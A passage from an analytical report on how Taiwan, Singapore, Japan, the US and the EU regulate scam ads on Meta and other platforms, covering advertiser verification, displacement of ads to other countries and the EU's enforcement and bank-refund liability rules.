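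The timing also suggests that verification was not the only cause. The ministry had already seen fewer investment and celebrity ads in December 2024, before the duty took effect, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025). Verification could still explain some of that early decline, because Meta started its checks before the deadline. The ministry also used the worst weeks of 2024 as the baseline for its June 2026 figures, so they would probably show some improvement even without new measures.

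The ministry's count may also fall faster than the fraud, because its software counts only the ads it recognizes and scammers change their methods. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA's Four Major Policy Initiatives Yields Remarkable Results in Taiwan's Digital Transformation*, Meta has trained its filters on fraudulent messages that the ministry reported. This is a sensible way to stop known scams, but it makes Meta's filters best at catching the ads that the ministry's software can already detect, so unfamiliar scams could escape both.

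Removals prompted by public reports, by contrast, have risen. Early in 2026 the ministry said that nearly 300,000 fraudulent items had been removed through its reporting system since it opened. By mid-July the total was over 500,000, so removals had run at roughly double the earlier monthly rate. These items include messages as well as ads, more people now use the app, and eight people have each sent more than 10,000 reports. The increase is therefore compatible with the fall in scam ads, but it makes a 99% fall in online fraud as a whole very unlikely.

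Other figures suggest that scammers have kept trying. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan since March 2024, an average of about 88,000 a week. Between October 2025 and March 2026, TikTok removed 45,063 scam ads after reports from the authorities and took action against 784 advertisers, all of whom had passed an identity check if TikTok was obeying the law.

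Meta's 29% figure has weaknesses too. It is an upper limit, and Reuters does not explain whether the tests counted ads, views or spending. The effect could also grow over time. At first, verification stops only scammers who cannot or will not show an identity document. It takes longer to reduce replacements, because banned scammers can return under other names until they run out. The ministry's figures are good evidence that two kinds of scam ad became much rarer in Taiwan, but Meta's are better evidence of how much verification can achieve at first.

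### Where the blocked ads went

Meta lets an advertiser choose several countries for one campaign, and its software divides the budget among them. When Taiwan began to require verification, the software stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads there and showed them more often in the other countries. A Meta document from March 2025 said that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that this "would go for harm as well".

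Suppose a scammer divides $1,000 equally among five countries, one of them Taiwan. If Taiwan blocks the ads, the software can spend $250 in each of the other four countries instead of $200. If the price per view is the same everywhere, views fall by 100% in Taiwan and rise by 25% in each of the other four countries, and the total does not change.

Displacement was partial, since Meta recovered "much" but not all of the lost revenue. It should also be weaker for scams with a local theme. A scammer who targets only Taiwan has no other country in the campaign where the budget can go, and a fake endorsement by a Taiwanese businesswoman would persuade few people in Brazil. A general offer of easy profits can move to other countries much more readily. Reuters does not name the countries that received the extra ads, so they may have been mostly small markets with few reviewers or large ones such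 as the United States.

Meta's staff concluded that unless the company enforced verification globally, it would be moving scams around more than fighting them. In briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, they also warned that regulators in the countries receiving the extra ads would probably crack down in turn. Reuters could not establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

People in Taiwan still benefit from the drop in scam ads. But a national count can't show whether scammers have moved their ads to other countries, so a government that judges its law only by that count will overestimate the law's effect on fraud worldwide. A requirement that covered many countries at once would leave scammers with fewer places to target.

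### Singapore's orders to protect particular faces

In February 2024 Singapore's police reported that scammers had reached more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims through Facebook or Instagram. From June to December 2024 the government let Facebook verify only selected advertisers, but warned that it would tighten the rule if scams remained rampant. Reports of scam ads on Facebook rose by 12% over that period, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities*. Meta then committed to having all its advertisers in Singapore upload a government-issued ID by the end of June 2025.

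The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025) notes that the police figures included unpaid posts, while Meta verified only people who bought ads. Scam ads could therefore have become rarer even as unpaid scam posts increased. The trial is weak evidence that selective checks fail, but it provides no evidence that they work.

Universal identity checks did not solve the problem in Singapore either. Police there disrupted about 2,000 Facebook ads, accounts and pages impersonating senior members of the government between June 2024 and June 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). On 24 September 2025 they issued a directive on these impersonations, giving Meta until 30 September to strengthen its face-matching in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there.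 Face-matching can catch a fake before anyone reports it, and priority review shortens the time a reported fake stays up.

If Meta failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, a court could fine it up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. Meta's 2024 revenue averaged S$1 million about every two and a half minutes. Taiwan's fines grow with the number of illegal ads, so unlike a single capped fine, they can become expensive for a company of that size.

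The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that Meta had to submit proof of its compliance by 31 October (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*, 2025). The ministry's *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) reports that the police later saw fewer scams impersonating the officials on their list, but that scammers had switched to people who were not on it. The notice gives no figures for either change.

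A second directive, of 27 January 2026, therefore extended the protection in stages:

- the remaining government office holders by 31 January
- people whom the police considered at high risk, including those whose impersonation had led to a police report, by 28 February
- "notable" Facebook users by 30 June, with face-matching but no priority review of reports

The second group could include a local doctor too obscure for Meta's celebrity programme, but only after someone has impersonated her. Each time the list is extended, impersonators can still use the most persuasive person left off it. Their move from ministers to doctors resembles their move from Taiwan to other countries, except that the same public remains exposed.

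National crime figures don't show how much the directives achieved. Cases in which scammers posed as government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), but that figure covers scams through every channel, and the first directive applied only from the end of September. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that losses from such scams fell significantly in the first half of 2026. Scam cases of all kinds also fell, by 14.4%, so Facebook's face-matching may have had little to do with the drop in losses.

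Singapore has since decided to make its identity checks stricter. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers against government records and block ads from unlicensed financial firms by 31 January 2027 (Chee, 2026). Checking official records should expose a forged passport in an invented name, but not a stolen identity. The licence requirement may prove more useful against investment scams, because it should also block advertisers who use genuine passports but have no licence to sell investments.

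### Cleaner search results in Japan

Japan also had a flood of investment scam ads and fake celebrity endorsements in 2024, and Meta feared that the government would require it to verify all advertisers. Meta's staff noticed that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library. The staff therefore worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

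According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the requirement.

Stone told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this work, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the Library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the Library means fewer scam ads on the platform. The deletions did protect people who would otherwise have seen those ads, but they also made the regulators' searches a less reliable test of how many scam ads remained. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the searches regulators usually run find 500 of them, deleting those 500 means the same searches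 will find none, even though 95% of the ads are still running.

Verification would have applied to every new ad, including those that no regulator thought to search for. Japan therefore gave up the requirement partly on the basis of regulators' searches, which covered only some ads. It is uncertain whether Japan would otherwise have passed the requirement, as the communications ministry declined to comment.

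Meta added the method to a "general global playbook", which Reuters reports it used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. The company also changed the Library so that searches now show only active ads by default, and its systems check ads again when they appear in a new search, according to Carrier Management. A search can therefore prompt a review, much as a report does, which helps the public. But a researcher who repeats a search may find fewer scam ads because of the first search.

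In Hong Kong, Meta negotiated to avoid a narrower requirement. Its staff helped financial regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a Meta lobbyist wrote in July 2025 that the regulators had relaxed rules that would have forced checks on financial advertisers. The lobbyist added that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that they have no authority to require advertiser verification.

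### What universal verification would cost

Meta estimated that setting up verification for all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. It could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified, or about $7.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to the documents, Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks.

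The revenue estimate is slightly larger than Meta's income from its clearest scam ads, which was about $7 billion a year. The Media Leader quotes a similar range from Amin, a Meta executive, who said "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024. Universal verification would therefore put a lot of scam revenue at risk, along with spending by some honest businesses that never submit their documents. It could also reduce demand for Meta's paid verification badge, which costs businesses up to $349.99 a month.

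Google accepted this kind of cost earlier, announcing in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers. In 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. It also introduced a special check for financial advertisers in South Korea, and user reports fell afterwards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *There's a Reason for Fewer Kakao Investment Rooms*. An internal Meta review found that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Google's wider use of verification may explain the difference, but the finding does not show that it does.

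Meta considered following Google in verifying all advertisers. Its policy staff planned to announce the change in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The leadership had changed its mind, according to a document that gave no reason. Meta instead set its goal of getting 90% of ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025.

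Google's percentage is a share of advertisers, while Meta's is a share of revenue. A few large companies can account for a lot of revenue, so Meta could reach 90% with most of its small advertisers still unverified. On 2024 figures, the remaining 10% would be worth about $16 billion a year, more than twice what the clearest scam ads earned, so Meta could in principle meet its goal without verifying any scammers.

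Meta may require an identity check depending on where an ad runs, what it promotes and whether the advertiser has broken rules before, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. The Record reports that Meta prefers this "risk-based approach" to a universal requirement. The approach depends on Meta recognizing risky advertisers in advance, and a scammer who opens a new account has no record of broken rules.

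### American scammers who had to show identification

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and "works best in concert with other, higher-impact tools". Political advertising in the United States offers a test of this view. Since 2018 Meta has required political advertisers there to provide an identity document and a US address, because Russian advertisers had posed as Americans during the 2016 election.

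Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* examined the biggest spenders on political ads in four periods ending on 1 July 2025. It classed advertisers as scammers if they met at least two criteria, such as promoting benefits that fact-checkers had identified as fake or having ads removed for deceptive practices. It found 63 scam advertisers, which had run over 150,000 political ads and spent $49 million.

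One of them, Relief Eligibility Center, ran a deepfake of President Trump promising every American a $5,000 cheque. It spent no more than $3,000 to target people over 65 in more than 20 states, a potential audience of over a million. Meta eventually removed the ad, but the Ad Library does not show when.

Meta had plenty of warning about the 63 advertisers, having removed ads from all of them within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. It disabled 35 accounts, six only after they had spent more than $1 million each. Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical copies of an ad for a fake spending card. Meta removed over three-quarters of the copies but kept accepting new ones.

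Some of the checks may have been poor. Health Benefits for Seniors, which spent more than $900,000, did not give the website or postal address that Meta requires in political ads. But even a perfect check would have achieved little without bans. Senior Health Daily USA named "American Relief Programs" as the organization paying for its ads, as did two dozen other advertisers that the researchers identified. Meta could have used the shared name to investigate them together.

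The researchers looked for scammers only among the top spenders, so their results cannot show how many other fraudsters the identity requirement kept out. Meta declined to comment to the researchers but told *The New York Times* that it enforces its rules vigorously and that scammers constantly change their tactics.

The case supports Stone's point that verification needs other tools, but Meta let many of the advertisers continue even after its other tools had found their ads. A scammer pays for a borrowed or stolen identity only once per ban. A $1,000 identity would add 0.1% to the expenses of an account that spends $1 million on ads before Meta closes it, but would double the expenses of an account closed after spending $1,000.

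## The European Union's duty to act without a fixed deadline

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide on reports of illegal content in a "timely" way but sets no deadline in hours, whereas Taiwan gives platforms 24 hours to remove a scam ad after an official notice. The European Commission can fine a very large platform for handling scam ads badly, but it took 31 months to reach a preliminary finding on Meta's handling of them. The EU is also about to adopt payment rules under which a platform that leaves reported fraud online may have to repay banks for victims' losses.

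### What happens after a report of illegal content

The Act requires every company that hosts users' content to let people report illegal items electronically. A complete notice contains:

- the reasons why the sender considers the item illegal
- the item's exact location, usually a web address
- the sender's name and email address
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate

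A viewer who has only a screenshot of a scam ad may be unable to give its online location. The rules also apply to reports of illegal content, so someone who picks "Report ad" and then chooses one of the platform's own rules as the reason may not get the same treatment.

The platform must confirm that it has received the notice and then decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It must also tell the sender the outcome without undue delay, explain how to challenge it and disclose whether software made the decision.

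A notice can also affect the platform's liability. The EU's safe harbour protects a host that does not know about an illegal item, or that removes it "expeditiously" once it knows. A notice gives the host this knowledge if a careful reader could see that the item is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A report of a fake investment ad should pass that test if it includes the real presenter's public denial. A platform that loses the safe harbour still owes the victim money only if the victim establishes a claim under national law, and the victim has no equivalent of the fixed damages that US copyright owners can seek.

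An organization can get its reports handled faster by becoming a trusted flagger. The regulator in its home country grants this status if the organization has expertise in a type of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms across the EU, except those run by small companies, must then give priority to its notices in that field and decide on them "without undue delay". The regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger that sends many inaccurate notices. Priority does not limit the wait, which ranged from a few hours to two weeks for Debunk.org.

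A platform that removes an item must usually give the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content spread in high volumes, so a platform does not have to explain the removal to a scammer who has uploaded 1,000 copies of an ad. If a platform rejects a report, the person who made it has at least six months to appeal to the platform and can also go to an independent dispute body. The Act normally gives that body 90 days to decide, but the platform does not have to follow its decision. An appeal can help against a fake profile that stays up for months, but it takes too long to help against an ad that runs for 12 hours.

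Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have a further duty that does not depend on reports. Every year they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. If a platform's ad review misses the same kind of deepfake every week, the platform has to improve the review, even if it promptly removes every reported ad.

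### Why the Act sets no number of hours

The notice rules cover every kind of illegal content on every host, from Facebook to a small web forum. A 12-hour limit would be too long for a scam ad that runs for six hours, but would not give a volunteer enough time to judge a disputed defamation claim. According to the Act's preamble, hosts should consider the type of content and the urgency of the case, and act without delay when someone's life or safety is at risk. The preamble also refers to a voluntary 24-hour benchmark for hate speech, but allows for more or less time with other content.

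The EU has set a fixed deadline where an authority has already judged the content. A 2021 regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders them to. Taiwan's limit for scam ads works in a similar way. A fixed deadline for every user's report would be riskier, since nobody has checked the report before the platform receives it.

EU countries have little room to add their own deadlines, because the Digital Services Act sets common rules for the whole EU. A German law used to give large social networks 24 hours to remove certain kinds of obviously illegal posts, but the Act replaced most of that law in 2024.

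A flexible standard could in principle be stricter than a fixed one. For an ad that runs for 12 hours, a "timely" decision could mean one within two hours, and the 12 days that Leakshield measured would be hard to defend. But a regulator has to show why a particular delay was too long. Under a 24-hour limit, an official needs only the times of the notice and the removal. Taipei's city government counted 77 late removals from less than four weeks of notices.

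### The Commission's case against Meta

On 30 April 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta over suspected breaches of the Act, including its handling of deceptive ads and a reporting system that was hard to use.

The finding on reporting came on 24 October 2025, almost 18 months later. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), Facebook and Instagram had no simple way to report illegal content and no effective way to challenge Meta's decisions. The Commission objected that reporting had unnecessary steps and confusing designs that could put people off, and that users could not add explanations or evidence when they appealed. It also found that Meta and TikTok gave researchers too little access to public data, which makes it harder for outsiders to measure how long fakes stay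 up.

The finding on scam ads followed on 3 December 2026, 31 months after the proceedings opened. The European Commission argues that Meta did not properly assess the likelihood and severity of harm from these ads. It says, for example, that Meta gave too little attention to AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, which the Commission takes as a sign that the company failed to learn from experience. The evidence included complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

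Besides better training for reviewers, the Commission suggests that Meta should:

- find out who is behind its ads, for example through advertiser verification
- make it easy for users to report large numbers of suspected scam ads
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments
- exchange warning signs with trusted outsiders, including banks, before harm occurs
- improve how it detects scam ads and acts on them

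The list does not include a removal deadline. Verification and warnings from banks could stop some ads before anyone reports them. Bulk reporting would help organizations such as Debunk.org, which can include only 20 links in each report.

These findings are preliminary, so the Commission has not yet ruled that Meta broke the law. Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from its clearest scam ads, and at least 12 times the penalties that its staff expected in the documents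 Reuters described. Poland asked for €250 million, a small fraction of that maximum.

But the maximum is a poor guide to what Meta would pay. *European Commission says Meta still allows millions of fraudulent adverts* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the Commission has already fined X, AliExpress and Temu under the Act. X's fine in December 2025 was €120 million. The Commission can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with a decision. For Meta that would be about $27 million a day, but the charge would apply to delay in obeying the Commission, not to delay in removing an ad.

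Meta rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, in addition to removing ads, and that it already uses advertiser verification and tools to detect faked celebrities. The Commission's complaint concerns the ads that get past these measures.

Consumer groups welcomed the findings and want similar action against other companies. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, a statement from the European consumer organization BEUC, cites evidence from 13 of its member groups that financial scams are widespread on Meta's platforms, TikTok and Google. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, said Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal", apparently meaning that it turned down the groups' reports. In CERT Polska's test, Meta refused 87%. The figures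 may differ because of the ads chosen, the reporting channels or changes at Meta since 2024.

### When a platform may have to repay a bank

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would attach a cost to individual ads that a platform leaves up. The Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a deal in November 2025. The Council, which represents the governments, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

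*Payment Services Directive 3*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that a platform will be liable to a bank that has refunded a defrauded customer if someone had told the platform about the fraudulent content and the platform failed to remove it. BEUC's *More protection when making payments* says the content must also have led to the fraudulent payment. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the Parliament's lead negotiator, René Repasi, says that platforms will have to reimburse banks "in certain cases".

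The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also requires a bank that traces a fraud to online content to tell the host without undue delay, using the notice procedure of the Digital Services Act. A notice that makes a platform liable will therefore probably need the same details as any other, including the ad's exact location. Banks can also apply to become trusted flaggers. If a precise report from an ordinary user can also make a platform liable, platforms would take a greater financial risk by rejecting reports like those in CERT Polska's test.

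The threat of liability will do little against ads that run for only a few hours, because banks often learn of a scam only from a customer who has already lost money. Its effect also depends heavily on how many hours or days courts allow a platform before ruling that it failed to remove an ad.

The regulation adds a check before publication. Very large platforms and search engines must ask anyone who advertises a regulated financial service, such as a loan, an insurance policy or an investment, for proof of authorization, which can be a registration number. They must turn away advertisers who do not supply it. Before they run the ad, they must also make their best efforts to verify the proof, for example against public registers, provided that automated tools can do so in a proportionate way.

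Singapore will require a similar licence check from the end of January 2027. In the European version, a scammer can copy a real firm's number from a public register, and only the advertiser is responsible for the number's accuracy. The check also works only if the platform recognizes an ad as financial. Taiwan avoided this problem by extending verification to all advertisers.

The Commission will supervise and enforce these rules for very large platforms, according to a covering note from the Council of the European Union. The Commission's case against Meta suggests that enforcement could be slow, but a bank seeking its money back would presumably not have to wait for the Commission.

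### Who pays for a €5,000 loss

Suppose that on Monday morning a Polish bank sends Meta a precise notice about a deepfake ad that has already cost one customer her savings. Meta leaves the ad up. On Wednesday another customer, Marta, clicks the ad and enters her bank login on a fake registration page. The scammers use it to take €5,000 from her account, and she tells her bank that evening.

The payment counts as unauthorized because someone else made it with stolen login details. The bank must refund Marta by the end of the next business day, and it can then claim the €5,000 from Meta, which knew about the ad. If Marta had clicked and lost the money on Sunday, before the notice, the bank would have borne the loss.

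The result also depends on how the money leaves Marta's account. The table covers the case where Meta ignored the notice and Marta was not grossly negligent.

| How the €5,000 leaves the account | Must the bank refund Marta? | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers use her stolen login | Yes | Meta |
| A caller using her bank's number persuades her to transfer it | Yes, if she promptly tells the bank and the police | Meta |
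| She transfers it to a fake investment firm | Usually not | Marta |
| She transfers it to a fake investment firm, and the bank ignores good reasons to suspect fraud | Yes | The bank, or Meta if the bank can reclaim the money |

Deepfake investment ads usually lead to the third outcome. Victims such as Judy Skene make the payments themselves, and The Portugal Brief points out that the refund for impersonation applies only when the fraudster poses as the victim's own bank, not as an investment adviser. If the bank owes no refund, it has nothing to reclaim from the platform, and Marta would have to sue for damages under national law. Lawmakers limited refunds because, according to the preamble, refunding every fraudulent payment would be very expensive for banks and could make customers less careful.

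Banks' duty to stop suspicious payments could help some of these victims. A bank with objective reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it does not, an honest customer does not bear the loss. The more warnings banks receive from platforms about scammers' accounts, the more often they will have such reasons.

Under the new regulation, some victims of stolen logins may have to wait longer for a refund than they do now. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a ruling of 15 October on a customer of a Polish bank who lost about €700 after entering her login on a fake website. The court held that under current law, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment immediately, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, and can try to recover the money from her later. The new regulation would let a bank with objective grounds for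 suspecting gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding the payment.

### Monitoring, over-removal and disputes about cause

Internet companies opposed earlier drafts of the liability rules. *EU Payments Services Regulation* (2024), by the internet providers' association EuroISPA, asked lawmakers to drop the liability article and rely on closer cooperation. *Shared Liability*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued that dividing liability among banks, telecom companies and platforms would create uncertainty, and that compulsory refunds could encourage people to pose as victims.

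The Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on platforms to monitor what their users post. The new liability does not conflict with this prohibition as long as it arises only after a platform learns of a specific item, because platforms then do not have to monitor everything to avoid liability. According to the regulation's preamble, checking financial advertisers does not amount to general monitoring either.

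Copies of a reported ad are harder to remove. If a bank reports one of 1,000 copies, the platform can find the others only by scanning ads that nobody has reported. In 2019 the Court of Justice accepted that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical copies of a defamatory post. Searching for known content can therefore be lawful, but a bank's notice may not have the same legal force as a court order.

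Liability could also lead platforms to remove honest ads. A platform might lose €100 by removing a reported ad, roughly the price of one Starmer deepfake ad, but risk having to pay €5,000 if it leaves the ad up. Removal is then cheaper whenever the chance of having to pay exceeds 2%. A competitor could exploit this by reporting an honest investment firm's ads. The firm would have some protection, because it can show its authorization and appeal, and platforms must stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. The incentive to remove honest ads is also weaker than the example suggests, because banks do not have to refund most investment payments that customers make themselves.

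Banks and platforms are likely to argue about what caused a loss. A victim may see an ad on Facebook, move to a chat app and pay after weeks of phone calls. If she left her phone number before the bank notified the platform, prompt removal would not have prevented her loss, even if the platform then left the ad up for days. If she saw the same deepfake on Instagram and YouTube, each company could blame the other. The bank may also struggle to prove what she saw if the ad has ended or its link leads investigators to a harmless page.

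In *Kto zapłaci za internetowe oszustwo?*, Poland's Financial Ombudsman, Michał Ziemiak (2026), argues that victims should get their money back quickly and leave the companies to settle who finally pays. This would help Marta if the scammers had used her login, because she would have her €5,000 before the bank and Meta began to argue, but not if she had made the transfer herself and the bank could refuse a refund.

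Other critics think that the regulation demands too little of platforms. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, finds that platforms have a weaker and less systematic duty to cooperate against fraud than payment companies do. Under the agreed text, banks must report fraudulent content to platforms, and very large platforms must set up a channel for communicating with banks, but they may choose whether to share data about suspected fraudsters.
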